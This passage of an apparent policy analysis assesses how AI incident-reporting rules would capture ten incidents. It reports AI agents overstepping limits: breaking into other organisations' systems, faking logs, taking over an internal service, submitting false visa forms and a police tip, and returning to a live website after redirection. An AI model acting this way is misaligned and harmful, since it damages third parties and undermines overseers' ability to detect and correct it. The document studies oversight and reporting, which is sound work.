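| Intrusion into OpenAI's messaging system | Missed | Missed | Missed | Missed | Arguable | Arguable |
| GTG-1002 espionage campaign | Missed | Caught | Missed | Caught | Missed | Arguable |
| Anthropic models breach three organisations | Missed | Arguable | Arguable | Caught | Caught | Caught |
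| OpenAI agents probe Hugging Face | Missed | Missed | Caught | Caught | Caught | Caught |
| Gemini breaches three companies | Missed | Arguable | Arguable | Caught | Caught | Caught |
| Anthropic model files visa forms | Missed | Missed | Caught | Arguable | Arguable | Caught |
| OpenAI agents take over an internal service | Missed | Missed | Caught | Arguable | Caught | Caught |
| OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face | Arguable | Arguable | Caught | Caught | Caught | Arguable |
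| False tip to Philadelphia police | Missed | Missed | Caught | Arguable | Missed | Caught |
| OpenAI agents breach the Medicare portal | Missed | Arguable | Caught | Caught | Caught | Caught |

### The arguable cases

California's channel would arguably catch only one incident, the Hugging Face break-in. The agents faked logs, which might satisfy the deception trigger, but the state said the incident fell below the threshold.

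The four cases that the EU's rules arguably cover were all break-ins, which fall under the Code's five-day category. But they apparently happened during tests, and it is unclear whether the AI Act applies to models before release. The Medicare case may also not have been serious enough. Australia's prime minister called its privacy consequences minor and said the agent had apparently not obtained citizens' personal data, according to UA.News' *Australia to consider mandatory reporting of AI incidents*, relaying The Guardian.

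According to the same article, OpenAI's agent got into the Medicare portal in June, OpenAI learned of it in August, and the company told the Australian government in mid-September. A five-day deadline counted from discovery would have expired by 5 September, so OpenAI was late in reporting the incident as well as in detecting it.

Whether an incident meets the federal definition depends on whether anyone instructed the agent. Anthropic's models were attacking what they had been told was a simulation, so they arguably followed instructions. It is unclear what Google had told Gemini to do.

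SAFE would cover unauthorised access to another organisation's system. The visa forms and the police tip went through public web forms, which anyone may use, though presumably not to submit invented information. The takeover of OpenAI's internal service affected no other organisation, so SAFE would cover it only if the final list of near misses included it.

The 2023 intruder never reached the systems where OpenAI keeps its models, so for the nuclear column, OpenAI would have had to judge whether he could have reached them from the messaging system. The visa case in that column is arguable because the model ignored the limits of its task but may not have crossed any technical barrier.

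An ASRS-style channel would accept reports of almost anything, but the FAA's promise of leniency excludes crimes and accidents. An AI version with the same exclusions might not protect employees who reported the 2023 intrusion, the spying campaign or a break-in as damaging as the one at Hugging Face.

### What the columns have in common

California's law clearly catches none of the ten incidents, and the EU Code catches one. The federal definition, SAFE and the nuclear-style tier each catch six, and the ASRS-style channel catches seven. No AI developer currently has a legal duty to use any of the four channels that catch the most.

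Three channels score six, but they catch different cases. The federal definition covers agents that do strange but fairly harmless things, such as filing visa forms. SAFE covers misuse by spies. Of the three, only the nuclear-style tier would catch the engineer who copied her employer's model weights. This supports having several channels side by side, which CSET argued for on other grounds.

No channel clearly catches the 2023 intrusion into OpenAI's messaging system. This gap is probably acceptable, since the intrusion was an ordinary break-in by a human. A general cybersecurity law such as CIRCIA suits it better.

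The scores depend heavily on the choice of cases. Eight of the ten are control incidents, all ten became public, and none is a theft of weights. The federal definition would score much worse on a set that included five such thefts.

It also contains only incidents at developers. *Incident reports as the practical AI regulator* (Neely, 2026) describes one at an evaluation firm. In October 2026, Trajectory Labs gave frontier agents an impossible task and told them never to give up. The agents searched for answers on the live website of Epoch AI, a research organisation, and impersonated its staff. Trajectory redirected them to a copy of the site, but they went back to the live one twice. Nobody was hurt, and both organisations published accounts, though no regulator required them to. SAFE's rule about agents that keep probing a live target would fit the case well. California's law and the EU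 Code place their duties on developers, so they would not cover an evaluator, whatever the threshold.

Open-weight models are a larger gap, because anyone can run them without the developer's knowledge. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) cites a June 2026 demonstration by University of Toronto researchers. They showed that publicly available models on local machines could power a worm, a program that spreads itself from one device to the next. If someone released such a worm, the model's developer would have no logs to search.

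### Why a trigger is only one link

An incident that meets a threshold still has to be noticed, understood and reported. The capture rate is the product of four shares:

Capture rate = share detected × share recognised as reportable × share over the threshold × share filed

Each share is calculated from only the events that passed the previous step. "Recognised" means staff realise the event is of a kind that might need reporting. The third share depends on the legal test.

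These numbers are illustrative, because nobody knows the real values for AI. Of 1,000 events, developers detect 600 (60%), and staff recognise 480 of those (80%). Only 48 of the 480 (10%) meet the threshold, and companies file reports on 90% of these. The authority therefore gets about 43 reports, a capture rate of about 4%.

If a lower threshold covered 70% of the recognised events, the authority would get about 302 reports, or 30%. If developers also detected 90% of events, it would get about 454, or 45%.

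The capture rate is the product of these shares, so the smallest share limits it most. With the high threshold, even perfect detection would raise the capture rate only to about 7%. With the lower threshold, detection becomes the smallest share. If a legislature lowered the threshold without improving monitoring, it would get most of the available improvement in this example, but the channel would still miss 70% of events.

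The shares can also affect one another. Companies may be less willing to report minor events than serious ones, so a lower threshold could reduce the share they file. In the example, that share would have to fall from 90% to about 13% to cancel the whole gain. A bigger danger is that companies might look less hard for events they would have to report, which would reduce the first share in a way no one outside the company would notice.

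The ten incidents can't provide a real value for the third share because they all became public, and public incidents are probably more serious than average.

Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, reached a similar conclusion by a different method. They wrote eight criteria for deciding when an AI incident needs an international response, then applied them to ten incidents they chose. Five qualified for escalation, two for a lesser alert, and three for neither. The framework worked well when a severe event happened at one moment and AI's role was clear, as in a state-sponsored spying campaign, but it worked poorly for harms that build up slowly.

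They concluded that a trigger depends on two earlier layers, the data somebody has and how the rules define an incident. A gap in either makes the trigger useless. For example, a law could require reports of "serious harm to health" from misuse, but a developer that sees only its customers' prompts can't tell whether anyone fell ill.

### How many reports are enough

The answer depends on what the recipient wants to do with the reports.

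One report may be enough to warn other developers, as it might have been for the contractor's mistake that led to break-ins by both Anthropic's and Meta's models. But the authority receives a report only if at least one of the similar events gets through all four steps.

Finding a repeated failure takes at least two reports that someone can connect. The next table assumes that the same fault causes ten incidents, each with the same, independent chance of being reported.

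| Capture rate | Chance of at least one report | Chance of at least two |
|---|---|---|
| 4.3% | 36% | 7% |
| 30% | 97% | 85% |
| 45% | More than 99% | 98% |

An increase from 4% to 30% makes a large difference for both uses, but a further increase to 45% adds little. A channel can therefore be useful for learning even if it misses most events. The real chances are probably lower than these, because incidents at one company aren't independent. A developer with poor monitoring may miss all ten for the same reason.

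Measuring how often incidents happen is much harder because, as in aviation, it also requires a measure of exposure. *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance* (Santoro, 2026) points out that regulators can calculate crashes per million miles for self-driving cars because they know how many miles the cars drive, but they have no comparable count for most other uses of AI. In the invented example, better detection alone would raise the number of reports by half.

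Knowing how many runs each company did isn't enough to compare them either. The UK's AI Security Institute found unauthorised real-world actions in 10 of 122 test runs, according to Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker*. Anthropic's first review found one break-in for every 47,000 runs. The Institute's rate is almost 4,000 times higher, but the Institute had allowed internet access and disabled some safeguards, and it counted a much wider range of actions. An authority would also need to know how many runs had network access and which safeguards were on.

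Small counts are also hard to interpret. Even if the authority learned of every incident and counted 12 in a year, that count would be compatible with a long-run average of anywhere from about 6 to 21, assuming incidents happen independently. A fall to 8 the next year would be very weak evidence that incidents had become less frequent.

For enforcement, the number of reports matters less than which incidents go unreported. One detailed report may be enough to start a case, but if officials act only on what companies send them, they will mostly punish the companies that report honestly. They need another source, such as victims, whistleblowers or inspections, so that companies that hide incidents risk being caught.

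### A handful of companies

De-identification works poorly because there are so few frontier developers. If LawAI's count is right, removing the company's name from a Californian report in January 2026 would have left two companies as likely senders.

Because it would receive so few reports, an AI authority could also investigate every one in depth. NASA receives about 100,000 a year and can do this for very few of them. If each case took two people two weeks, the 80 incidents California attributes to OpenAI would take 320 person-weeks, or about seven investigators working for a year. Covering four companies with that many incidents each would take 28 investigators. This would be expensive for a new office but would cost little compared with the companies' security budgets.

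Investigating every report also reduces the need for a high threshold. A legislature may set a high threshold because it expects more reports than officials can read, but it isn't clear that so few senders would produce that many.

### GovAI's seven recommendations

In its September 2026 brief, GovAI recommended seven changes to reporting rules. Only the first two would change the cells in the table directly.

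| Recommendation | What it would mainly improve |
|---|---|
| Include near misses in mandatory reporting | Share over the threshold |
| Include incidents in training, evaluation and internal use | Share over the threshold |
| Require independent investigations of serious cases | What the authority learns from a report |
| Make it easier to trace an agent to its developer | Detection |
| Specify which data developers must keep | Detection, and later investigation |
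| Try out safe harbours | Share filed, and candour |
| Require repairs, follow-up and shared lessons | What happens after a report |

The EU column would improve the most. The second recommendation would settle whether the EU rules cover models before release, which could mean that the four arguable cases are caught. Adding near misses could also bring in the probing of Hugging Face and the takeover of OpenAI's internal service. Those two cases require both changes because they happened before release and were at most near misses. The EU rules would then catch seven of the ten cases.

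California would gain much less. Its law already covers internal use, and an incident is a near miss only if it almost caused a particular harm. If that harm is death or injury, the visa forms still don't count, because nobody was nearly hurt. To cover them, California would have to change its list of harms or adopt event thresholds like SAFE's.

California legislators weakened a provision on reporting hacks so that it applied only when physical harm occurred, according to San Francisco Public Press' *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*.

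The third recommendation matters most for the Hugging Face case. According to Mission Local, METR and Redwood Research could investigate only because OpenAI allowed it, and they agreed not to examine how well OpenAI had investigated or repaired the problem. Mission Local reports that their investigation covered 26 June to 13 July, which is longer than the one week Fortune reported but still leaves out the warnings in May. An investigator with legal powers would not have had to accept those limits.

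Keeping more data would help with incidents that companies discover late. The SAFE draft already lists nine kinds of evidence to preserve, including prompts, permissions and records of human approval. TinyFish's *what the evidence list actually defines* warns that institutions may miss an event that leaves none of the listed evidence. A list should therefore set a minimum and allow for evidence nobody expected to need.

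IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, by Kolt and colleagues, also proposed safe harbours, along with a kind of bond. Developers would pay a deposit when they joined a voluntary scheme and get it back gradually if they took part in good faith. This might work better than a small fine, because a company that failed to report an incident would lose its deposit, though somebody would still have to discover the failure.

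### The case against lower thresholds

One objection is overload. Even if an agency can cope with a few hundred reports, a developer's staff must sort through far more alerts to find them. Sidhu and colleagues note that monitoring systems already produce many alerts that people must check, and that this burden may grow as AI systems do. Staff who are busy writing up minor events may miss a serious one.

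A strict event threshold can also produce many trivial reports. If an agent opened the same forbidden file in each of 3,000 test runs, the company would have to file 3,000 reports about one mistake in its settings. Gomez and colleagues explain that DORA, the EU's rules on digital resilience for financial firms, requires firms to combine related incidents with the same root cause and judge them together. The same approach would turn the 3,000 events into one report, and could also make a group of minor events reportable when no single one was.

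Near misses need a filter too. Gomez and colleagues ask whether the event revealed a way of failing that could affect other systems. The June takeover at OpenAI would easily pass this test, but a case where an agent tried one wrong password and stopped probably would not.

One proposal sets three conditions for pre-harm reports of the most dangerous events: there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely without action, and no single party can see both the cause and the harm. The theft of model weights clearly meets the last condition. The World Health Organization similarly requires notification of even a single case of smallpox.

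The objection about legal drafting is harder to answer. If more events become reportable, lawyers will review more reports, and a company that fears a lawsuit may send a short, carefully worded report that contains almost no information. The formula would still count the event as captured. A lower threshold could therefore raise the capture rate while the authority learns less from each report.

More staff at the agency would not fix that. A short first notice with a few standard fields might help, because it leaves less room for evasion. Eurasia Review suggests fields for the agent's assignment, the boundary it crossed, the evidence, how the operator contained it, and the effects. But candour also depends on legal protection, so GovAI's first recommendation is much stronger when combined with its sixth.

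The risk of overload and trivial reports is a good reason to group incidents and keep the first notice brief, but a weak one for setting a threshold that almost no incident meets. The UK discovered the problem with such a threshold when its rules for essential services produced few reports.

### Near misses in other countries

Legislators who want to require reporting of AI near misses have few examples to copy. Schwab and colleagues found no binding duty to report them in the twenty jurisdictions they examined, which included the EU but not the United States or China. Only two instruments address harm that has not yet happened, and both are non-binding.

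Under the EU Code, a near miss reaches the AI Office only if the provider decides that it changes the case for the model's safety. Under South Korea's guidance for financial companies, a company should report immediately when an AI incident that could grow into a systemic risk "has occurred or may occur", so it need not first decide whether its safety case still holds. However, the Korean guidance covers only one sector and has no penalty.

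Requirements for ordinary incident reporting are also limited. Ten of the twenty jurisdictions have no reporting duty of their own, although two, France and Germany, are subject to the EU's. Schwab and colleagues found 27 provisions that require or recommend some kind of report, and 19 of them state no consequence for not reporting. Outside the EU, no AI provider in the sample has a binding duty to report serious incidents. These figures come from a draft with data up to 30 July 2026, so they may change.

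India is the only jurisdiction in the sample that deliberately omits penalties. Its guidelines describe a planned national database of AI incidents where reporting carries no threat of punishment, similar to the arrangement NASA offers pilots.

None of the twenty has a body responsible for combining reports from different providers. Even catching a good share of incidents would therefore do little to reveal repeated failures, because reports of the same fault might be held by different offices.

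The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a broader survey, gives a slightly better picture. It found that fewer than 30% of the 24 countries it assessed (seven at most) had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. A country could meet this measure without making reporting a legal duty.

Some governments are reconsidering whether to make reporting mandatory. After the Medicare breach, Australia accepted all 18 recommendations of an urgent review, including one to consider mandatory reporting within set periods. In the UK, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) listed mandatory incident reporting among ten gaps in the country's approach to AI. Neither step creates a duty to report yet, and neither government has said whether such a duty would cover near misses.
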